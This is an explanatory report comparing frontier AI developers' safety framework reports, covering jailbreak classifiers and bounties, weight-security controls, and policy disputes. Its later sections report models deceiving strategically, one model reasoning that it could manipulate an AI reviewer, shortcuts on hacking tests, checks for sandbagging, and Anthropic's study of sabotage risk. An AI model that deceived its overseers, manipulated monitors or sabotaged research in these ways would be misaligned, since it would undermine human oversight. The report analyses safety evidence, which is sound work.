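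- **Offline monitoring.** Slower and more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards to detect jailbreaks that got through.
- **Vetted exemptions.** Customers with legitimate needs, such as biology research, can apply to use the model without some of the blocking. Anthropic checks the organisation, its record and its security.
- **A bug bounty.** Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, the top reward works out at $520 an hour.
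- **Threat intelligence.** Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- **Rapid response.** Anthropic expects to fix many jailbreaks by adjusting the classifiers within one to ten days. Deeper flaws could take weeks or months.

Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch. The threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company was considering whether to extend the classifiers. Anthropic later disclosed another gap in their coverage (see section 6).

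### The evidence that the defences work

Much of the evidence about human attackers comes from older classifiers. Anthropic had run a public challenge in which people tried to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons, with feedback on the quality of each answer. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Methods that had worked on seven questions still took at least three more hours on the last one, and the sixth question required at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was correct, so in that respect the challenge was easier than a real attack.

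Anthropic also compared the attackers' successful answers with those of an unguarded model, giving points for correct specific details. Across the eight questions, the attackers averaged about 4.8 points and the unguarded model about 7.0. The attackers scored slightly higher on one question, 4.8 to 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the gap reflects the rules of the challenge, because attackers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

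In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a previous version without finding a universal jailbreak that worked well on most questions.

Anthropic lists several reasons why these results might not carry over to Opus 4. The production classifiers are smaller than the ones in the challenge, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, both of which could make them easier to beat. Some questions are easier to get answered than others. Attackers were also new to this kind of defence and will probably improve. The challenge was about chemical weapons, while the production classifiers covered only biology, a difference Anthropic does not list.

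To connect the old results with the new system, Anthropic tested both systems on the same set of past attacks from outside testers, all of which had drawn out at least half of the details in an unguarded answer. The older system, which had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them. The release candidate, the near-final version for Opus 4, blocked 98.3%. This is decent evidence that the new classifiers are at least as good against known attacks. It is much weaker evidence about new attacks, because people who attack a live system change their methods when it blocks them, and a test on a fixed set of attacks doesn't capture this.

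The other automated results have similar limits. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. It blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of the items in two public sets of questions on dangerous biology and virology. Anthropic did not expect it to block everything in those sets, because their creators deliberately left out the most hazardous questions.

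Before the release, people also attacked Opus 4's classifiers in a version of Anthropic's bug bounty, where the classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. In most cases the leaked information was much lower in quality than what an unguarded model would have given, "but this has varied". Anthropic had fixes for all of the jailbreaks.

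The most direct test of the threat model is in an appendix. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a background in science or engineering but none in biology, and asked them to spend up to 16 hours on a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a recently discovered, expert-written jailbreak on demand. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

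This is the strongest piece of evidence in the report because it measures what an attacker could do after beating the defences. But with only eight people in a group, the study could easily miss a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The jailbreak group also had technical problems at the start, and Anthropic gave it an extra day to compensate. The result covers one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would give the same result.

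Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair the defences. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, had language models write many variations on the attacks in the first half, and trained a classifier on them. The training cut the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

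The method also caused more false alarms. The classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce this. It also expected some future jailbreaks to get around the method entirely and to need new kinds of defence.

### The remaining threats

Anthropic then goes through seven ways an attacker could still get lasting help from the model. It considers the first by far the most important and the others unlikely.

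| Route | Why Anthropic thinks the risk is low |
|---|---|
| Using a highly effective jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks should rarely exist, and the company should notice and fix them quickly |
| Finding a private jailbreak | The attacker would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and other testers did |
| Buying a private jailbreak | The seller would have to keep it from everyone who might report it, and the buyer would risk detection |
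| Abusing a vetted customer's exemption | Anthropic checks these customers and monitors their use |
| Stealing the weights | The ASL-3 security measures make this very hard for most attackers |
| Using a copy that someone else stole and shared | The thief would have to spread it without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down |
| Asking only innocent-looking questions | The classifiers also look for harmful aims behind harmless questions |

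Anthropic makes a rare numerical prediction about the first route. It expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A 90-day project could therefore include as many as 9 to 18 days on which the jailbreak worked, and an attacker who saved up questions for those days could ask dozens of them. The protection against this route thus depends on whether an attacker needs a continuing conversation with the model, as Anthropic assumes, or can make do with occasional long sessions. Anthropic adds that such jailbreaks would probably make the answers somewhat worse, and that it would consider more burdensome measures if they were more common than expected.

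### When the company would reopen the case

The argument depends on assumptions that could stop being true, so Anthropic lists what it will watch. The list includes

- new evidence on how long an attacker needs the model, or on how many potential attackers there are;
- universal jailbreaks in public circulation;
- leaked access keys from exempt customers;
- products on which the safeguards work differently;
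- black-market prices for jailbreaks that exceed the bounty.

If a change could seriously weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer also has to consider all these factors before Anthropic releases a new kind of model, puts an existing one into a new product, or offers a form of access that makes the safeguards harder to enforce, such as fine-tuning. These checks are in addition to the yearly review that the policy already required.

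This part seems to fall short of the standard's requirement to fix the evidence in advance. The list's only figure is the estimate of one day in five to ten, so an outsider could not tell at what point the argument had failed. The possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, are examples, not commitments.

### The security half

The activation report is the only public account of how Anthropic met the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. It analysed six ways to attack the company, including infected laptops, tampered software and office break-ins, and had outside partners check the analysis.

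The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large, so a low limit would make theft slow enough to catch. If, hypothetically, they took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

Another control requires two people for any access to the weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, explain the reason, and get a colleague's approval. The approval expires automatically. Company computers now block any software not on an approved list. Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and Claude helps check routine changes.

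At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10% the company had expected the standard to require. Anthropic also listed several industry security certifications and wrote that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design.

Outsiders can judge from the safeguards report on misuse whether those defences are likely to work, but they have much less to check here. The public text describes the security controls but gives no results from Anthropic's simulated attacks, no findings from the auditors and no account of remaining weaknesses beyond a general list of plans. One of these plans was to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls, but Anthropic did not disclose how many there were. The table that matches controls to requirements also leaves some of them out. Some secrecy is reasonable,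 since a full account of the defences would help thieves, but outsiders can only take Anthropic's word that the security controls work.

The public text on misuse has gaps too. Anthropic removed company secrets, information that could help attackers, and analyses it was still revising. The activation report covers threat modelling and the safeguards on partners' systems, two of the standard's seven requirements, only briefly, and refers to internal documents for both.

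### The dispute over changed commitments

On the day of the launch, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of dropping a commitment, made in its 2023 policy, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The article pointed out that Anthropic was now releasing a model under ASL-3 and that the current policy did not define ASL-4.

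A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. They also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the board's role in approving changes. After publication, the company added that its policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who led the Alignment Stress-Testing team and was commenting in a personal capacity, called a version of the charge false, citing the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and the system card's tests for both. The person he was answering apologised and withdrew the claim.

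Hubinger was right that the thresholds existed and that Anthropic had tested for them. But the 2023 promise was broader, requiring Anthropic to define both the abilities and the warning tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. By the release, Anthropic had some tests for CBRN-4, one of them without a pass mark, but had not yet written down what the ASL-4 protections would be. AI R&D-4, despite its name, required only ASL-3 security and an argument about misalignment.

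Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the launch. In the policy's change log, it explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, and that it would instead review the whole list whenever it upgraded its protections. The reason is sensible, and Anthropic followed its own procedure, so it did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4. It was less open about the change on its public web page, where it described the March revision as minor and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

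The other dispute was about the exclusion of sophisticated insiders from the security standard (see section 2). The change took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote. Besides its argument about CBRN-3, Anthropic gave a reason for applying the exclusion to AI R&D-4, the other threshold that requires ASL-3 security. Its concern at that threshold was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

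Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had "quietly" relaxed the standard at the last minute. His main point was that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If it covered most technical staff, the change was large. It could also weaken the defence against outsiders, because criminal groups often get in by taking over an employee's account. He added that the standard had to last until the next one applied, and by then models might be able to speed up AI research considerably and be well worth stealing.

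Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, since otherwise it would have had little reason to make it. He acknowledged that there were innocent explanations; for example, the company might have been relying on temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up. He also thought the immediate stakes were fairly low, and that most other AI companies had worse security commitments. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights gives some protection against a rogue employee, whether or not the standard demands it. But a security safeguards report would have had to address his question about compliance, and Anthropic did not publish one.

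The argument resumed in November 2025 with a forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The post pointed out that the weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post argued that this had to include teams at those cloud companies, which Anthropic probably could not stop. Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, commented on the post. After exchanges with people at the company, the poster's best guess was that Anthropic counts the cloud companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, a group the May footnote excludes. If so, the footnote extends well beyond Anthropic's own staff, although the policy's list of attackers refers only to "internal employees".

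## Which other developers publish separate safety framework reports?

Google is the main other developer that publishes separate safety framework reports. It published one on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and a much longer one on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, each in addition to a model card. Amazon published a separate evaluation of one model after releasing it. OpenAI and xAI have put their results in the card itself, and some developers have published very little.

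### Google before Gemini 3

In late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A week after that article, Google issued a short card for the model. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once for each family of models and additional reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, including one "coming soon".

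An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that the phrase "once per model family" meant Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated the detail of Google's biological and chemical results "moderate" and that of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 "high". In August, Google issued a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that uses more computation on hard problems, and in November it published its first framework report.

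### Two documents on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long. It covers the model's design, training data, benchmark scores, intended uses and tests for ordinary harmful content. The last page, on severe risks, has a table with a sentence or two on each of five risk areas, and a link to the full report.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is 25 pages long and contains the same table, word for word. The rest explains how Google identified the risks, what it tested and why it concluded that the model was safe enough to release. Google explains its general benchmarks in a separate document, so readers have to piece together three documents, as *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* points out.

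Google sets a critical capability level by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability each requires. It also sets a lower alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches this threshold, Google investigates further. If it still can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level, it applies protections. This resembles Anthropic's burden of proof, though Google applies a safety margin for the limits of its tests and does not publish the size of that margin.

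The threat modelling varies a lot between areas. For CBRN weapons, Google drew on public literature, case studies and surveys of experts, and it calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain. For AI research it didn't try to put numbers on the harm, because the threats are too abstract and have no history. It lists four of them:

- malicious actors who build dangerous AI more easily;
- developers who rely on untrustworthy AI to do their research;
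- a destabilising concentration of power;
- progress too fast for institutions to follow.

Google argues that a model can cause severe harm through misalignment only if it understands its own situation and can hide its actions about as well as the best humans, so Google tests for those two abilities.

| Risk area | Main tests in the report | Google's conclusion | Finding absent from the card |
|---|---|---|---|
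| CBRN | Knowledge questions, open questions, expert red-teaming | Below the alert threshold | Outside testers rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate" |
| Cyber | 12 hard hacking challenges and 13 simulated attacks | Alert threshold met, critical level not reached | Two of the 11 solved challenges involved an unintended shortcut |
| Harmful manipulation | A study with 610 people, and simulated conversations | Below the alert threshold | The model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
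| AI research | Five machine learning tasks | Well below the alert threshold | Outside testers found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models |
| Misalignment | 4 stealth and 11 situational awareness challenges | Critical levels not reached | Outside testers found a tendency to deceive in some circumstances |

### Cyber risk in both documents

Google began with more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per case then estimated what each stage had cost, and Google estimated how much of the stage AI could foreseeably automate. A model reaches the critical level if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm.

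Nobody can measure that help directly, so Google uses hacking challenges as a substitute. It built 50 with an outside partner, covering reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Twelve are "hard", meaning suitable for an experienced professional. The model plans, runs commands, writes scripts and searches the web until it captures a hidden "flag" or runs out of steps. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts.

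Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It solved two of the 11 through a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them. This took the model over the alert threshold.

The scoring rule is generous to the model. A model with a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 75. That is sensible for an early warning, since a real attacker can also try again, but 11 out of 12 does not mean the model succeeds on 92% of attempts.

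Google warns that Gemini 3 Pro's scores are not strictly comparable with those of earlier models, because it gave the new model longer runs and extra tools, including a custom web search. Google also lists a larger number of attempts among the new model's advantages, but by its own figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200.

Google's argument that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the critical level depends on a newer set of 13 challenges, none of which the model completed. Each simulates a whole attack, in which the model has to break in, map the network and break in again. If Google allowed 75 attempts here too, a model with a 4% chance of solving a given challenge on each attempt would probably have solved it at least once. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could rarely carry out such an attack by itself.

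It is weaker evidence about the critical level, because that level concerns help to human attackers. Someone who can do the one stage the model can't might still save a great deal of time and money on the others. Google's threat model breaks costs down by stage, but Google gives no results by stage for the 13 challenges. It calls the results preliminary and hopes to publish more. It also gives no formula for turning solved challenges into lower costs, and relied instead on its cybersecurity experts' judgement of the results.

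Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but much less successful on hard tasks. These findings are consistent with Google's own results, as Google concluded. Faster work on easy tasks also saves attackers time, though, and the report gives no estimate of how much.

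The card summarizes this as two scores, 11 out of 12 and 0 out of 13, and notes that the model met the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. The summary is accurate and includes the uncomfortable score. But it omits what the challenges involve, that one success in 75 attempts counts as solving a challenge, and that the more reassuring result was preliminary.

### What else the card leaves out

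The history of the CBRN alert is probably the most important omission. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert earlier in 2025. At first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but further analysis concluded that it had not. In September, Google revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert under the revised version.

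Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a laboratory benchmark about planning how to copy pieces of DNA, and there was no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. The newer model was therefore at least as capable on these tests, yet it did not trigger an alert. Google says the new threshold is better calibrated to real harm. This explanation has some merit, because answering questions about biology is a long way from doing it in a laboratory, and the red-teamers mostly found that the model saved time on public information. But the card doesn't indicate that anything changed, and Google gives no figures for the old or new threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the threshold.

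Google also considered early results from a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. Novices did physical laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from the internet alone. This is better evidence than a written test because practical skill is one of the main obstacles to making a weapon. Google reports finding no evidence of dangerous help, but it gives no numbers, and the trial used an older Gemini model.

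On misalignment, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations. They argued that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its situation. The whole argument therefore rests on weak ability, and it gets weaker as models improve. The card includes the ability scores, 3 of 11 and 1 of 4, but not the deception they are supposed to make harmless. (The report is slightly inconsistent here too. It mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another.)

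Low scores are reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform because it suspected a test. Google looked for this behaviour, called sandbagging, and found none. However, some transcripts showed Gemini 3 Pro identifying its setting as artificial. In one stealth test, its reasoning raised the possibility that its reviewer was another language model that it could manipulate. During training, its transcripts sometimes expressed frustration when a situation seemed impossible, and one included the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google calls this early work, and these pages are some of the most useful in the report because they let readers judge how seriously to take the other results.

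The report also has two pages on whether people can understand the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Google rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible. It says it penalises long reasoning during training but, with minor exceptions, doesn't reward the model for what the reasoning contains. Rewarding the content could teach a model to write reassuring reasoning that doesn't reflect what it is doing.

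Google ran its CBRN and misalignment tests mainly on a similar, earlier version of the model, and outside testers also used an earlier version. Google argues that the final version showed no material gain in ability, and it ran a few extra CBRN tests to check. The Future of Life Institute's next comparison, from November 2025, credited Anthropic with running its final rounds of tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

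The report does not name the outside testers, who chose their own methods. It contains Google's summaries of their findings, not their own reports. Google says their findings on CBRN, cyber and AI research were consistent with its own results. That may well be right, but the only source for it is Google, whose model they tested.

### Protections get less than two pages

Google trains Gemini 3 Pro to refuse dangerous requests and filters user inputs. The model should not give concrete help with an attack, but it can discuss textbook material, known software flaws and defensive methods. Internal and external red teams try to break these protections, including with universal jailbreaks. The report gives no success rates, hours of testing or repair times. It describes security only by listing familiar types of control, such as access management and physical security.

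Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level, so Google regarded the protections as a precaution and did not have to prove that they were sufficient. Google nevertheless states that its cyber protections "substantially reduce the risk posed", and the report gives no measurements to support this claim.

The result is closer to a capability report than to a safeguards report. By contrast, Anthropic published a safeguards report but no capability report for Claude Opus 4 (see section 3).

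### Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to the card

Google did not write a new framework report for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has about three pages on severe risks, more than the Gemini 3 Pro card, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. In mid-2026, Google DeepMind still promised on its safety page to give "full results" in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards, but the only report listed there was the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

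In the new card, Google explains its alert thresholds more clearly than before, calling the distance between the alert and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This assumption no longer holds once a model has passed the alert, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had already done for cyber. Google then has to test directly whether each new model has reached the critical level, and the details of those tests matter more.

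Google gave less detail on cyber capabilities. It wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the critical level, and it gave no score on either set of challenges. It also wrote that the model did considerably worse in Deep Think mode once the extra computation was taken into account. The linked framework report contains the previous model's scores, which are not enough to check these claims about the new one. The expert in Fortune had raised a similar problem with publishing one report per model family.

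In other areas the new card is more informative than the old one. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human-written solution, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.04. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's overall score as substantially below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be well above the human reference level. That may be reasonable, since these tasks take hours and real research takes months, but Google gives neither the threshold nor its reasoning.

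The manipulation results are also easier to interpret. In these studies, some participants talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with the usual arguments. Researchers then compare how many in each group changed their minds, signed a petition or offered to donate. For both models, the largest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, meaning the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. Google judged this to be below the alert threshold, but again did not say what the threshold was.

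Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google still judged the model to be below the alert threshold because its other results were uneven. Three months earlier, Google had cited Gemini 3 Pro's weak situational awareness to argue that the deception found in that model was unlikely to do severe harm. The new card does not repeat that argument or mention the deception.

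### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, before Google's next full report. The new version added "tracked capability levels". These require some assessment and protection when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Anthropic had relaxed its security requirements on insiders in May 2025 (see section 3).

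*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on 30 September, and general release followed on 13 October. On the same day Google published a model card, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to safety for a wider audience. The detailed evidence is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long.

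Like the Gemini 3 Pro report, the new report covers CBRN, cyber and manipulation in turn, with threat models, an assessment against the critical levels and outside testing for each. Unlike that report, it also has about eight pages on whether the protections against misuse work. Google separately assesses coverage, which is how much dangerous content the protections catch, and robustness, which is how well they hold up against people trying to break them. For robustness, Google rates how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether one exists. In November 2025, it had offered no results on coverage or robustness.

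Another long part of the report covers loss of control, the danger that people can no longer reliably direct or stop AI systems. Besides scores against thresholds, the report includes two "holistic" assessments, one for AI research and one for loss of control, and the second lists its key assumptions. On AI research, Google concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" but that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved. A separate chapter covers the model's behavior, including cheating on tasks and going beyond its instructions.

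Google's report covers in one document what Anthropic divides between a capability report, a safeguards report and a risk report. This makes it easier to see whether the protections match the model's abilities, but the document is long, and readers need the model card or the executive summary to find the conclusions.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon were each the first major model of a new generation, so Google has roughly followed its 2025 plan to publish a full report for each family and cards in between. If it continues, the next models in the Gemini 4 series will have only a card. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, came out four weeks after Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

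### OpenAI keeps its reports inside the card

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to publish information about its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, but not the reports themselves (see section 2). For the rest of that year, it published this information in its system cards. The card for o3, released a day after the new framework, has a section on the tracked risks, where OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "high" threshold in all of them. The framework therefore did not require a Safeguards Report for o3.

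OpenAI first treated a system as "high" in biological and chemical ability in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. It did so as a precaution, and did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. In both cases, OpenAI described the ability tests and the protections in the system card, so readers got both on the day of release, which is more convenient than Google's arrangement. However, OpenAI did not publish the internal report that its Safety Advisory Group had considered, so readers could not compare it with the public account.

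If a developer publishes safety results only in system cards, a model without a card has no public results. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, explaining to Fortune that the model was "not a frontier model". Separate reports leave the same gap if the company decides which models get them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism does not show that any particular system card was wrong, but it is serious because he knew how the company put the cards together. It came less than two months after OpenAI warned about the cyber ability of Astra (see section 2).

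### Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Chinese developers

Amazon has published one document that closely matches Google's. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in July 2025, assesses the company's most capable model for risks involving CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It combines automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people, and concludes that Nova Premier was safe to release. Amazon had put the model on sale at the end of April, more than two months before it published the assessment.

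xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started from nothing. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison found no biological or chemical results for Grok 3. Then came xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, about six weeks after the model's launch. In it xAI described its measures against requests that would make chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons easier to develop. By April 2026 the format was more systematic. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has one section on malicious use, one on loss of control, and one that assesses CBRN, cyber and manipulation abilities under the company's own framework. All of it is inside the card.

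Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised both. The institute found only minimal biological and chemical results in the Llama 4 card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes Meta's documentation for its later model Muse Spark as much more explicit about thresholds, outside evaluations and how the company decided on release, and groups it with Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.

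Microsoft has had a safety framework since February 2025. The institute leaves Microsoft and Amazon out of its comparisons, so neither has faced the same regular scrutiny as the others.

Among Chinese developers, the institute found no biological or chemical results for DeepSeek's R1 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4 in July 2025. Its November edition added Alibaba. The closest Chinese equivalent to a framework report was *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. The laboratory tested a range of models, many from other developers, in seven risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. It used yellow and red lines, much as Anthropic had in 2024 (see section 1). No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical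 risks.

That report's advantage over the company documents is that it applies one set of tests to many developers' models. It is less useful for judging a particular release, because the laboratory could not see other companies' internal protections and had no say in whether they released their models.

The table compares these documents with Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report. "Outside checks" means that outsiders tested the model, reviewed the report, or both. For most of these documents, they only tested the model.

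| Developer | Document | Separate or inside the card | When published | Redactions and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards report on Claude Opus 4 | Separate | At release, May 2025 | Redacted, with the kinds of removed material listed; outside experts advised on the threat model |
| Google | Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro | Separate, with a summary in the card | Month of release, November 2025 | No redactions marked; unnamed outsiders tested an earlier version |
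| Google | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inside the card | Month of release, February 2026 | No redactions marked; no outside tests of severe risks described |
| Google | Safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon | Separate, in addition to a card | Month of general release, October 2026 | Outside testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation |
| OpenAI | Results for o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Inside the cards | At release, April to August 2025 | Outside groups tested the models |
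| Amazon | Evaluation of Nova Premier | Separate | More than two months after release, July 2025 | Testing included attacks by experts |
| xAI | Results for Grok 4 | Inside the card | About six weeks after release, August 2025 | xAI's own tests |
| Meta | Results for Llama 4 | Inside the card | At release, April 2025 | Little detail for outsiders to check |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk analysis of many models | Separate | After the models' release, July 2025 | Itself an outside check on other developers' models |

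## What did Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report argue, and did its reviewers agree?

On 28 October 2025, Anthropic published a report of about 60 pages on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act against the company's intentions and so help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report. Both accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning.

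In the pilot report, Anthropic tried to judge how much risk remained after accounting for the model's abilities, its behaviour and the protections around it, whereas a capability report deals with thresholds. A weaker model that works unsupervised on the company's training code may be more dangerous than a very able one whose work is all checked by a person.

### A rehearsal for a future duty

Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold (see section 2). Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so no decision depended on the report, and the model had already been on sale for five months. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the exercise practice in the post announcing the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They wanted to learn what problems such a case would raise, find gaps in the company's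 protections, and try out a process for internal and outside review.

The report uses evidence up to 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft to the reviewers. Anthropic finished the text on 26 October after several rounds of revision. The report mostly describes the situation in early summer, and the later edits clarified that description without adding new safeguards.

Anthropic chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because it was not claiming to have reached any particular level of safety. Samuel Bowman, the lead author, said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), that Anthropic also avoided "safety case" because in other industries the term implies decades of failure statistics, which AI safety lacks.

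The report covers only sabotage by the model itself, not harm that people deliberately cause with its help or ordinary faults such as flattering users or cheating on coding tests. Anthropic argued that the report's conclusion extended to Claude Opus 4.1, a close relative of Opus 4, but not to its newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet was more capable, and both models were more aware of being tested. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report.

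### What Anthropic argued about the model

Anthropic's argument starts with three claims, about the model's abilities, its skill at concealment and its goals.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially when it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes. It cited the tests in the system card as well as everyday mistakes. Opus 4 sometimes got two- and three-digit sums wrong, called software functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model that makes such mistakes would probably struggle to carry out a long secret plan.

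Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 might be pretending to be weak. It thought this very unlikely, because it had trained the model heavily for reliability and because poor performance led to the model getting less access and use. Its models had also improved gradually, whereas faking weakness would have required a jump from real unreliability to being both reliable and good at hiding it.

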